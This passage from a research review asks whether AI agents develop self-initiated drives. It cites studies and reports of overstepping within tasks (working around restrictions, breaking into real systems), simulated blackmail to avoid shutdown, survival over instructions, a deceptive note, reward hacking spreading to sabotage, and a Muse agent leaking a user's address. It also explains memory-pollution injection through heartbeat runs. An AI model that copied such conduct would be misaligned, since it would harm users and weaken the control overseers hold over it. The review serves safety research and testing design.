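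These results suggest a conflict between privacy and protection from manipulation. The reward for accuracy works only if developers know the truth about each user. They already know it for simulated students, but for real people they would have to collect personal details. A reward for certainty needs no such records, but an agent can earn it by making people easier to classify. It could steer them towards a stereotype, or ask leading questions until their replies fit one.

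Even the reward for accuracy does not account for whether a question is intrusive. Wan and colleagues also built a simulated fitness adviser whose users have 20 attributes, including age, income and injuries, of which only five affect the right exercise plan. Their estimator predicts only the plan, so an agent has less reason to ask about the other 15. But they tested this setting only with a scripted adviser, and they leave privacy to future work. Limiting which facts the agent may ask for or keep would protect users more directly than any change to the reward.

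### Turning curiosity into caution

The error used to guide a curious agent's exploration can also be used to identify what a system should distrust. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies this idea to a common way of using language models, in which the model writes N answers and a second model, the reward model, picks the best. Accuracy rises at first as N increases, but then falls because a larger set of answers is more likely to include a strange one that the reward model overrates.

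As in random network distillation, a small predictor learns to copy another network, in this case the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. Its error then counts against an answer:

score = reward model's score − λ · error

Suppose one answer scores 2.0 with an error of 1.5, and another scores 1.6 with an error of 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the first drops to 1.25 and the second to 1.5, so the system chooses the second.

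The table shows accuracy in per cent, first at the best N and then with 512 answers. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on school maths.

| How the system chose | School maths | Harder maths | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

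On the two unfamiliar kinds of problem, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer. The reward model evidently scored answers poorly there, so the results may overstate the benefit of caution. Typical answers can also be wrong, and a penalty on unfamiliar ones will sometimes reject a real discovery. The method chooses among finished answers and doesn't train the model that writes them, so it can't give that model a drive. The results also don't show that caution would prevent reward hacking during training, when the model could learn to make bad answers look typical.

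### Whether a drive remains

These studies all measured accuracy, variety, confidence or the quality of conversation. None compared how often a model took unrequested actions before and after training with a bonus, so it is an open question whether a bonus gives a model a drive that persists after training.

Training on maths problems gives a model little chance to develop a drive. Each run begins with a question and ends with an answer, so the model can't earn the bonus by starting something on its own. To develop a drive, it would have to extend its preference for unusual solutions to situations quite unlike its training. Other habits do persist without the bonus, however. Punjwani and Goldblum's student models never received the novelty bonus, yet they used a wider range of solution methods than models trained on correctness alone, apparently because they had learned from the explorer's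 answers. This shows that a disposition can pass from one model to another through training data, though variety in solving problems is not itself a drive. The filter checked for errors and repetition, so it would not have caught a tendency to act unasked if it came with a correct answer.

The teaching model comes closer to having a drive. After training, its weights still make it likely to ask about the student, although it no longer receives a reward for asking. This may just be good teaching. Researchers could test this by telling the model the student's preference at the start and counting how many personal questions it still asks. If it kept asking when the answers couldn't help it teach, it would have a drive to learn about people.

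Researchers could run a similar test on other models by giving them tools and a task that is already finished, with no bonus, and counting the actions they take next. The comparison should include a copy of each model trained for just as long on correctness alone, because ordinary training can also teach a model to seek reward.

The test will matter more as developers extend exploration bonuses from maths to agents. Punjwani and Goldblum expect bold exploration to be especially useful in long agent tasks and open-ended science. There, a novelty bonus could reward an agent for trying an unfamiliar command as well as an unfamiliar line of reasoning. Keeping only runs with correct results would not remove those in which the agent also did something unrequested along the way.

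## Do language-model agents start things without an added drive?

Language-model agents do things nobody asked for, even without an added intrinsic reward. Most known cases have a simpler explanation than a drive. Either the prompt invited the agent to choose its own activity, or the agent was continuing a task someone had set. The best evidence for something like a drive comes from reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to seek whatever it believes a grader will reward. That could explain why agents overstep within a task, but nobody has shown that it makes them start tasks of their own.

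The phrase "self-initiated" can cover four different things. Take an agent with access to a company's files:

- **Free choice:** a user tells the agent to do whatever it likes, and it reorganises the files.
- **Extra steps:** a user asks for a summary of a locked file, and the agent finds a way round the lock.
- **Standing goal:** a user once told the agent to keep the files tidy, so it reorganises them every night.
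- **General disposition:** whatever its task, the agent also makes copies of files that it doesn't need.

Only a general disposition would be a drive, and it should show up in unrelated tasks and under differently worded prompts.

### Agents that may do as they like

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models (GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) in a loop without giving them a task. Each time an agent finished a response, the software started it again with its full history and a note it had written to itself. The agent could store and search notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. It could not run code. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, for a total of 18 runs.

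Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agents set themselves projects. One o3 agent began by studying ant colonies, devised a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warning scents, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced through the code by hand and found four bugs. In another four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it reread its notes first, so it switched to predicting broader types of action. This isn't curiosity by the standard of Amayuelas and colleagues, which excludes predictions about a system's own output. In the remaining seven runs, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature. An Opus agent decided that its identity was more like a jazz improvisation than a ship whose planks are replaced one by one.

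Some models behaved consistently across runs. The agents pursued projects in all six GPT-5 and o3 runs and philosophy in all three Opus runs, while Grok produced one run of each kind. Szeider used settings that leave little randomness in a model's choice of words, which may have made runs of the same model more alike. But Grok's runs varied even at the lowest possible randomness setting.

The prompt largely explains why the agents did anything at all, although Szeider calls the behaviour spontaneous. Each agent was told that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and "must proactively choose what to explore", so doing nothing would have been disobedient. The prompt does not explain why o3 chose algorithms and Opus chose philosophy. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible source of these patterns, and suggests that GPT-5 and o3 also have a strong bias from training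 towards completing tasks. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so later stages of training probably account for part of the difference.

In its runs, Opus wrote about consciousness without being asked to, which seems to count against Suleyman's claim that AI will not come to seem conscious by accident. Szeider suggests that developers may have to actively suppress such writing. But the prompt told the agents that they "exist in cycles" and gave them no task, which made their own existence an obvious subject.

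No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. This is mildly reassuring, since any of them could have asked the operator for either. But they had no tools to extend a run or gain access to anything, and ten cycles is a short time.

### Staying alive in a simulated world

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study from the Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, varied how much motivation the prompt supplied. Twenty agents, using the same open model from DeepSeek, started on a 50-by-50 grid where food was scarce. Each agent lost one unit of energy per step and died when its energy ran out or after 100 steps, whichever came first. Agents could eat, give or steal energy, reproduce, and leave written notes for others to find. The researchers ran each version five times, for up to 3,000 steps.

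| What the prompt said about motivation | Average length of a run | Notes written per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,590 steps | 2.3 |
| The agent is free to choose its own goals, such as exploring, surviving or fighting | 1,671 steps | 5.3 |
| A desire to create and innovate drives the agent | 108 steps | 9.6 |

Even when the prompt didn't explicitly mention motivation, the agents kept their population going for about 16 lifetimes. They must have found food and reproduced, although reproducing used up energy. But this prompt still supplied a good deal of motivation in other ways. It described each agent as a living being that would die without energy, and it listed personality traits "determining the way you act", including the strength of the agent's reproductive drive. Another version left out the traits but included a line about choosing goals freely. No version left out both the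 traits and that line, so the study can't show what the agents would have done without either.

The agents sometimes did unpleasant things that nobody had asked for. One left a note warning that there was little food in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it hoped to mislead the others and have a clear path. Such behaviour was rare, and agents shared energy far more often than they fought. These comparisons rely on Claude models that read the logs and labelled each agent's actions.

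Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for survival behaviour more directly, also in a world where agents died when they ran out of energy. When told to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal zone, many agents abandoned the task to avoid dying. This is better evidence of a tendency to survive than staying fed, because the agents went against an instruction. But characters in stories and players of games usually try to avoid dying too, so the agents may have been continuing a familiar kind of text. Avoiding death could also have been a means to the task, since an agent that dies on the way can't deliver the treasure.

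The last row of the *TerraLingua* table suggests that any such tendency is weak, at least in that model. In that condition, the prompt gave agents a standing goal to create and repeated it at every step. Although the prompt also asked them to balance creativity with survival, the agents wrote notes and neglected food, and their populations died out after little more than one lifetime. A robust survival drive should have kept them seeking food despite a few sentences in the prompt about innovation.

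### Going too far with a task

The best-documented misbehaviour of real agents is taking extra steps within a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

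Anthropic considers them much less serious than some incidents it disclosed earlier in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later assessed its incidents and found that the models had kept trying to solve the exercises they were given, except in some cases where they tried to end the task. They did not conceal evidence or coordinate with other copies of Claude.

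In the same assessment, Anthropic's researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then let Mythos 5 continue from there. It acknowledged that real harm was more likely and attacked anyway. So a mistaken belief that everything was simulated can't fully explain the attack. An added drive isn't needed to explain it, because the exercise had already given the model a reason to break in.

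Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tried to measure how often agents take harmful steps when no user has bad intentions and nothing is malfunctioning. They used language models to write 1,396 scenarios, each with a safe way to solve a problem and a tempting harmful one. In one, an AI system has little time to summarise a hospital's patient records before the next ambulance arrives. It could work faster by sending the records to an outside service, but that would expose private data. Across 21 models, agents took the harmful action in 20.9 per cent of scenarios on average, and at least considered it in 24.8 per cent. Claude 4.5 did best, at 10.7 per cent.

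Chen and colleagues call this "intrinsic" misalignment and break it down by motive. Agents took the harmful action in 26.0 per cent of the scenarios about saving effort and 15.8 per cent of those about resisting shutdown. But these motives are labels for the pressure that the researchers built into each scenario, so the rates measure how often each kind of situation led to the harmful action, not what the model wanted. When Chen and colleagues read 20 of the failures closely, they judged that in 16 the agent had recognised the competing values and put something like speed or convenience ahead of safety. This is poor judgement about how to do a task, and it can do a lot of harm even if the agent has no goal beyond the task.

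The prompt explained part of the behaviour here too. In a sample of 400 scenarios, GPT-4.1 took the harmful action in 25.8 per cent when its prompt described it as risk-tolerant and in 17.0 per cent when the prompt described it as risk-averse, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Whether the prompt called the scenario real or simulated made a difference of only ten scenarios out of 400, which could easily be chance. An instruction to avoid anything legally or ethically questionable cut the rate from 20 to 17 per cent. With that instruction, the model stopped taking the harmful action in about 8 per cent of scenarios but started taking it in another 5 per cent. Some of those changes would probably have happened if the same prompt had been run again, because the model's choices are partly random. A fairly stable rate of bad decisions remained across all these changes of wording, and a drive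 is only one possible cause of it.

### Goals under threat

Tests of self-preservation usually give an agent a standing goal and then threaten it. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or other insider misconduct in up to 96 per cent of the scenarios in a simulated company. In one run, the model read emails suggesting that the company would shut it down, and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The model was most likely to behave this way when it faced replacement or when its assigned goals conflicted.

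An agent with a goal has an instrumental reason to avoid replacement, since it can't pursue the goal once it is replaced. But Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic later favoured another explanation, tracing the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself. Anthropic says that newer models no longer behave this way. On Anthropic's account, the simulated company resembled the start of a familiar story, and the model continued the story. The two explanations are compatible, because stories about a machine that fights to survive usually give it an instrumental reason to do so.

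The rate also depends heavily on the test. Chen and colleagues included blackmail among their harmful actions, and their models used it in only 0.3 per cent of the relevant scenarios. Some of the difference may come from testing different models. Still, the results fit a learned response to particular situations better than a drive for self-preservation, which would be unlikely to appear in nearly every run of one test and almost never in another.

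### What ordinary training can instil

Some behaviour is harder to attribute to the user's goal because it works against that goal. Anthropic has published case studies on its Alignment Science Blog in which a model protected another model, shaped an evaluation or steered a human co-worker, contrary to a user's instructions. Agents altered records, hid a change to some code and mislabelled a transcript. These cases might reflect a general disposition, but to establish that, researchers would have to find the same tendency in the same model across unrelated tasks.

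Researchers have a better method for measuring reward-seeking than for measuring the other dispositions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) assumes that a reward-seeker does what it believes its grader rewards, so its behaviour should change when that belief changes. If researchers convince a model that its grader prefers one way of writing a loop in a program, and the model starts writing loops that way, it may be seeking a high score, or it may have concluded that users like such loops too. The researchers therefore teach the model that the grader and the user prefer different things, and see which preference it follows. They instil these beliefs by training the model on invented documents that present the preferences as facts, so nothing in the prompt reveals that a test is under way.

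In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported tests of OpenAI's o3 using contrastive beliefs of this kind. They compared versions of the model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training, and found that later versions sided with the grader more often. Nobody had added a reward for pleasing graders as such. The disposition grew because training reinforced whatever scored well, and attending to the grader evidently helped the model score well.

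*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that this will become more common as training becomes more varied. A simple count shows why that is plausible. If a model practises one task 1,000 times, a trick that works only on that task can earn reward 1,000 times, and so can a general habit of looking for what the grader wants. If the same 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task-specific trick can earn reward only ten times, while the general habit can still earn it 1,000 times. The prediction comes from a mathematical framework, so experiments still have to show how large the effect is.

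One experiment suggests that bad behaviour learned on some tasks can spread well beyond them. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, described in International Business Times UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, researchers trained an experimental model on real coding environments from Claude's development. The model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do any of these things. However, the researchers had given it information about ways to cheat, so its training was not entirely ordinary.

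These results support Bengio's view, against Suleyman's, that a model can acquire something like a drive that its developers did not design. They don't show that the model will act when nobody has asked it to. A reward-seeker needs a task, or at least a belief that somebody is grading it. Between tasks, it might be unusually passive or look for work, depending on whether it believed that graders reward restraint or initiative. Højmark and colleagues' finding is therefore most useful for explaining why agents take extra steps during a task, since an agent that cares about its score has a reason to get round a restriction that would make it fail.

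### Raising the cost

Researchers can test whether an agent values a behaviour for itself by making the behaviour require more effort and seeing when the agent gives up. Psychologists do this with animals. They might require a rat to press a lever 2 times for food, then 4, 8, 16 and so on. The point at which the rat stops shows how much effort it will make for that reward.

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, adapted the idea to small reinforcement learners. A tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat all of it. A short agent could reach only shrubs and could digest only yellow fruit, so it needed the tall agent's help. The tall agent's reward was

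r = r_ext − β · max(R_tall − R_short, 0)

where R_tall and R_short are running totals of each agent's recent reward. The second term penalises the tall agent for getting too far ahead of its partner. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They then placed a desert between the red and yellow fruit, so that the tall agent had to spend time without food to help. The wider the desert, the more help cost.

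The agent with the highest β consistently gave the most help as the desert widened, and the agent with the lowest gave none once it had widened. The test therefore correctly ranked the agents by the strength of a motive that the researchers had built in. That is a good sign, although there was only one agent for each value of β. Mao and colleagues also point out that an agent may keep helping only because it is slow to adjust when any behaviour becomes harder. To check this, they would need to make some morally neutral behaviour harder as well. They had not yet done so, and they drew no conclusion about the agents' morality.

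Making an activity more demanding measures how strong a motive is, but it doesn't by itself show whether the motive is intrinsic. Mao and colleagues give the example of someone who volunteers for a charity to impress a date. He may accept very long shifts if he is keen enough, but he reveals his motive when the date moves to another job and he stops coming. A complete test should therefore remove the benefit as well as make the activity more demanding.

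The two steps fit together in a simple formula. Let v_int be the value an agent places on a behaviour for its own sake, v_inst what the behaviour contributes to some other goal, and c its cost. An agent that weighs these correctly continues as long as

c < v_int + v_inst

and once the behaviour no longer helps with anything else, it continues only as long as c < v_int. Suppose an agent is writing a report and loses points for every file it opens. If it stops opening files at a cost of 8 points when they are relevant, and at 3 points when they are plainly irrelevant, then 3 points of its motive are intrinsic and 5 are instrumental. If it cares only about the report, it should stop opening irrelevant files as soon as they cost anything.

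This is harder to test in language models because a penalty stated in the prompt, such as 3 points for opening a file, may not affect the model's behaviour. Raising the same penalty for a neutral behaviour, such as adding a decorative title page, would show whether it has any effect. The prompt also has to make clear that the files are irrelevant, or the agent may open them in case they are useful.

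None of the studies of agents in this section ran the full test. For the workarounds that Anthropic reported, the test would be to tell the agent partway through that the task no longer needs the restricted data. If the agent then stopped trying to get around the restriction, it had been doing so for the task.

### Asking models what motivates them

An easier approach, used by Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, is to ask models how motivated they are to do various tasks. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated their motivation from 0 to 100 and gave similar ratings when asked twice (an average correlation of 0.88). They gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining code and low ratings to ones such as counting from 1 to 1 billion.

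The ratings had some connection to behaviour. When a model had to choose between two tasks and made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average. Higher ratings also went with better answers, as judged by another language model, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41, which account for roughly 11 to 17 per cent of the variation in quality.

Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had motivation, but make no claim about an inner state. Even the "as if" claim needs care, because the kind of task alone accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in the models' motivation ratings. A model can give counting to a billion a low rating because it has learned from human writing that the task is tedious, and do it badly because it is practically impossible. The low rating and the poor answer would then go together without either causing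 the other. The ratings correlated at 0.47 with people's predictions of what would motivate a human. Models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which people thought would motivate a human but not an AI.

The researchers also tried to change the models' motivation. Telling a model that it would earn $1,000 raised its motivation rating but did not reliably improve its work. Telling it that the task was probably too hard and that there was "no point in trying hard" lowered both the rating and the quality of the work. But that message comes close to asking for a poor answer, so a model that simply followed instructions would respond in much the same way. Every experiment also gave the model a task or a choice between two tasks, so none tested whether it would start something unasked.

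Szeider's study shows how unstable self-reports can be. After the ten cycles, he asked each agent to rate its own conscious experience from 1 (none) to 10. He then swapped the underlying models, so that one model answered for a history another had written. GPT-5 gave 1.0 for its own histories, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave 7.3 for the same ones. Grok gave 1.0 for its own histories and 9.3 for Sonnet's. The ratings depended on both the model answering and the history it was given. Szeider asked about experience, not motivation, but reports of motivation could vary in the same way.

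What models say about an action also differs from what they do. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 approved of the harmful action in about 3 per cent of cases when asked whether it was ethical. When offered a choice between that action and a safe one, it chose the harmful one in 13.5 per cent. As an agent with tools, it took the harmful action in 20 per cent. Researchers looking for a drive can use self-reports to help decide what to test, but they need to observe what the agent does.

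### Testing idle agents

The most direct test would be to give an agent working tools but no task. A timer would start each run, as it does for always-on products, and the prompt would contain only the time and a note that no action was needed. Other runs would invite the agent to do as it liked, or give it a standing goal. Comparing the runs would show how much activity comes from the invitation or the goal.

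Researchers would repeat this in unrelated environments, such as a hospital office, a software company and a chemistry laboratory. Each would contain the same few opportunities: an unfamiliar data set, an offer of wider permissions and an option to keep the agent running for longer. An agent with a general disposition should take the same kind of opportunity in all of them, under many wordings of the prompt. If it explored the laboratory's data but ignored everything in the hospital, the environment would explain its behavior better than a general disposition would.

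Whenever an unrequested behaviour recurred, the researchers would make it take more effort and ensure that it could not help with any task. They would also train some copies of the model on invented documents saying that graders reward initiative, and other copies on documents saying that graders reward leaving things alone. If the behaviour varied with what the copies had been taught, the agent would be seeking reward. If both groups kept doing it despite the considerable extra effort, the agent would seem to value the behaviour for itself.

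To find where a tendency comes from, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model from successive stages of training. A tendency that was present before reinforcement learning probably came from text or from imitating good answers. One that grew during reinforcement learning would fit Højmark and colleagues' result. Researchers could test Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail by training two small models that differ only in whether their training text includes stories about self-preserving machines.

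If Suleyman is right, an agent with no designed motivation will do nothing in nearly every run in which it is given no task. If Bengio is right, some unrequested behaviour will recur across settings and persist despite the added cost. A model that chooses its words partly at random will occasionally do something pointless, so the researchers would need enough runs to distinguish a recurring preference from chance.

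## How much safety does waiting for a prompt give?

Waiting for a prompt limits how often an AI system runs, and usually means that somebody is expecting the result. It does little to limit what the system does once it starts. Developers can also remove this protection easily, because running a stored prompt on a timer turns a reactive model into an always-on agent without retraining. Limits on what a system may do without approval matter more for always-on agents, but systems that wait for a prompt need them too.

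### A timer and a checklist

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. A feature called the heartbeat wakes it at regular intervals. One cycle goes like this:

1. A timer fires. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour for users who connect to Anthropic's models with a login token.
2. The software decides whether to go ahead. It skips the run if the assistant is busy, if the time falls outside hours the user has set, or if the user's checklist file is empty.
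3. The software sends the model a stored message as if the user had just typed it. The message tells the model to read the checklist and follow it strictly, to leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and to reply with a fixed code if nothing needs attention. By default, the model also receives the conversation so far.
4. The model either does something with its tools or declines by sending the code, in which case the user normally sees nothing.
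5. The exchange joins the session's record, and the software notes when it last ran each scheduled check. The next run starts from there.

In a loop where a timer prompts the model and a checklist gives it a goal, the agent needs no drive of its own, and the model's weights stay the same. Even Bengio's Scientist AI could run in such a loop.

OpenClaw's sample checklist for the agent includes an instruction to look for anything urgent in the user's inboxes. Another instruction is to write down what is missing when a task is blocked, and to ask about it next time. A chatbot without memory couldn't follow the second instruction, because it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next.

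Two options give the model more control over its goals. If the checklist file doesn't exist, the run goes ahead anyway and the model decides what to do. This is close to the test of an idle agent with working tools and no task, although the earlier conversation may still suggest a task. Users can also add a line to the stored message that lets the agent rewrite the checklist when it becomes outdated. The agent would then be writing part of the instructions for its own later runs, so its objective could drift far from what the user first wrote, even without any intrinsic reward.

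Users may not notice how often heartbeat runs happen. By default, a run sends nothing to the user's messaging apps, and the chat history hides both the stored message and the replies that report nothing.

### What 17,520 runs a year add up to

A run every 30 minutes comes to 48 a day, or 17,520 a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a harmful act that nobody requested, and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one such act in n runs is

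P = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

| Schedule | Runs a year | Chance of at least one harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Five prompts a day from a person | 1,825 | 17% |
| A timer every hour | 8,760 | 58% |
| A timer every 30 minutes from 9 am to 10 pm | 9,490 | 61% |
| A timer every 30 minutes, day and night | 17,520 | 83% |

To get the risk in the last row back down to 17 per cent, the developers would have to make harmful acts almost ten times rarer, at one in about 96,000 runs. A model that is safe enough as a chatbot may therefore not be safe enough on a timer, even if it behaves the same way each time it runs.

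The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose instead that one agent in 100 has a badly written checklist that leads it to do harm in one run in 100, while the other 99 never do any. The average is still one harmful run in 10,000, but now only 1 per cent of agents do any harm in a year, on either schedule. The faulty agent does harm about 175 times a year on the half-hour timer and about 18 times with five prompts a day. Someone reading the answers is also more likely to catch the first mistake.

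Runs also differ in risk. A timer run that finds an empty inbox gives the model little opportunity to do damage, whereas a person's request might involve an afternoon's work on a company's servers. If each timer run were a tenth as risky as a prompt, 17,520 of them would carry a 16 per cent chance of harm, about the same as five prompts a day. OpenClaw skips some runs, so 17,520 is the maximum. This arithmetic is a reason to measure how often unprompted runs go wrong, but it doesn't by itself show that always-on agents are more dangerous.

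### What dots and Muse do unasked

Large companies now sell agents that work between conversations. OpenAI launched dots in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser. Once a user gives it a goal, it can "keep making progress between conversations", according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

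A dot also looks for work by reading the apps its user has connected while the user is busy with something else. OpenAI calls this proactive research. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) gives examples from the launch. One early tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. Inside OpenAI, dots start investigating bugs as soon as they are reported in Slack, the messaging app. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes how a dot might notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request if the user agrees. The same announcement extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and said that they were on by default for large organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise.

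In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter who had been sceptical of agents, describes setting up an OpenAI dot on her phone and giving it no goal or other input. It began sending her notifications about things it had spotted, which "honestly amazed" her. OpenAI's designers had given dots the standing goal of finding ways to help before anyone asks, so the notifications are not evidence of a drive, even though they look self-initiated.

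OpenAI has kept several checks on dots. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that the tools for background research are read-only, so a dot can't send messages, change anything in the connected apps or control a browser during that research. Any action that follows from the research goes through a separate check. Purchases need the user's approval, and users must change their own passwords. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists Custom Rules, where users set preferences for what a dot may do. A new view in the app shows background work and lets users stop or redirect it.

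*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) describes Meta's rival agent, Muse, as having a virtual machine for each user, its own email address, and graded permissions for the services it may use. Those permissions didn't stop Muse from giving a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without the user's consent and inviting them there, according to TechSpot. A rule requiring approval for purchases would not have prevented this, because giving out an address costs nothing and takes one message. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, arguing that the agent failed to identify itself properly.

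TechSpot also questions the timing of OpenAI's launch, which came less than a day after the company held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the newer model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised actions. Dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra, but persistence is a large part of what an always-on agent offers customers, so the pressure to increase it will continue.

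Reynar, whose company offers its own AI assistant, complains instead that a personal dot works for only one person. If a supplier emails a new contract renewal date, the colleagues who have to act on it also need to know. He is writing about usefulness, but Yang and colleagues' experiments with bystanders suggest a similar point about safety, that an agent working all day for one person has more opportunities to get in other people's way.

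### Who starts a run

Of the four properties of a reactive system, always-on agents most obviously give up the human trigger. Requiring a person to start each run limits the number of runs, and that person is usually around to see how the run went. A run started by a timer can go wrong in the middle of the night, when nobody is watching.

Limiting the schedule can restore part of this protection. OpenClaw's users can restrict heartbeats to waking hours or turn them off. OpenAI lets people on its free plan have three active scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day. That allows up to 1,095 runs a year, which would carry a 10 per cent chance of harm on the same invented figures. OpenAI may well have chosen this limit to save money, but it would still reduce risk.

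Waiting for an input also gives little protection if anyone can supply one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026 describe scheduled tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, when someone posts in a Slack channel, or when a proposed code change on GitHub is updated. These tasks are strictly reactive, but anyone who knows the user's email address can start a Gmail-triggered task and choose the text that the model reads. If each malicious email independently had a 1 in 100 chance of misleading the agent, someone who sent 100 of them would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

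A timer is safer in one respect, because a stranger can't decide when it fires. But a stranger can still leave a message for the next run to find. An ordinary chatbot has a similar weakness when a user asks it to summarise a web page, because the page's author may have hidden instructions in the text. So whether a system waits for input matters less than whether it can tell its owner's instructions from everyone else's words. An agent with a standing goal from its owner has an advantage here over a system that follows whatever instructions are in its latest input, because it can at least compare a stranger's request with that goal and has a reason to refuse if the two conflict.

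The best replacement for a human trigger is therefore to let outsiders start a run without letting them decide what the agent may do. For example, the agent could read and summarise a stranger's email but need the owner's agreement before replying or sharing a file. OpenAI's event-driven tasks partly do this by pausing when they reach an action that requires approval.

### When should an assistant speak up?

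Once no person starts the run, something else has to decide when acting is worthwhile. An, in *When Should the Agent Speak?*, surveys research on this question for always-on assistants such as smart glasses, and organises it around a single rule: intervene if and only if

expected benefit of acting > expected cost of interrupting

The survey finds that two groups of researchers have worked on the problem and almost never refer to each other. From 1999 to 2017, one group carefully measured the drawbacks of interrupting people, but had no software that could do much for them. Since 2024, a second group has built capable agents and rediscovered those drawbacks piecemeal, with some papers measuring false alarms and others mental effort, social awkwardness or computing power.

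For a safety case, the rule must count the damage a mistaken action could do as well as the interruption to the user, or it will favour acting without asking. Suppose a dot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its user forgot to send an invoice. Sending a forgotten invoice is worth $200, sending a client the same invoice twice does $400 of damage, and a reminder costs the user $2 of attention. A reminder is then worth 0.6 × 200 − 2 = $118, while sending the invoice without asking is worth 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 400 = −$40. A designer who counted only interruptions would value sending it without asking at $120, because that interrupts nobody, and would prefer it to the reminder.

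An also points out that developers have no good way to train this judgement. Designers of health apps can randomise whether the app sends a prompt at a given moment and measure an outcome that researchers have validated, such as whether the user goes for a walk soon afterwards. General assistance has no comparable outcome, so developers have no shared, validated reward for being proactive. An proposes a benchmark with an explicit cost term and tests whether its scoring can distinguish reference policies, using 131.5 hours of labelled material.

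Without a validated measure, a company might reward an agent whenever users open or accept its suggestions. XiaoIce's training similarly rewarded long conversations. Such a reward would be extrinsic, but it could still teach the agent to seek attention, and the agent might keep offering help when nobody benefits. If so, training for proactivity would be more likely to create an unwanted drive than an exploration bonus on maths problems would, because it directly rewards the agent for acting without a prompt.

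### What one run leaves for the next

A lack of memory makes long plans harder to carry out, but it also limits how long mistakes last. If a system without memory picks up a false claim from a web page on Monday, it won't carry that claim over to Tuesday. Developers of always-on agents deliberately give up this protection. Dots start with what ChatGPT remembers about the user, and an OpenClaw heartbeat normally shares a session with the user's chats.

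Sharing a session creates a route for attacks that a separate background program would not have. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes the steps. During a heartbeat, the agent reads outside text, such as a message or a post. The text enters the shared session, although the user sees little or none of it. When the user later asks a question, the model answers with that text in its context. If the post falsely claimed that a software package was safe, the agent might recommend the package the next day, and the user would not know where the advice came from.

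OpenClaw can run each heartbeat in a fresh session, which keeps most such material out of the user's chats. The option is off by default, and the documentation recommends it mainly to save money, because it cuts the text the model reads from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. A fresh session doesn't remove all memory, since the agent can still read and write files. A stronger safeguard would also label everything the agent stores with its source, so that the software could keep the agent from later treating a stranger's text as an instruction.

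Forgetting also has drawbacks. An agent with no record that its user corrected it yesterday may make the same mistake every night. The session record can also help someone work out what an agent did, provided that the agent can't edit it.

### Whether a goal stays the same

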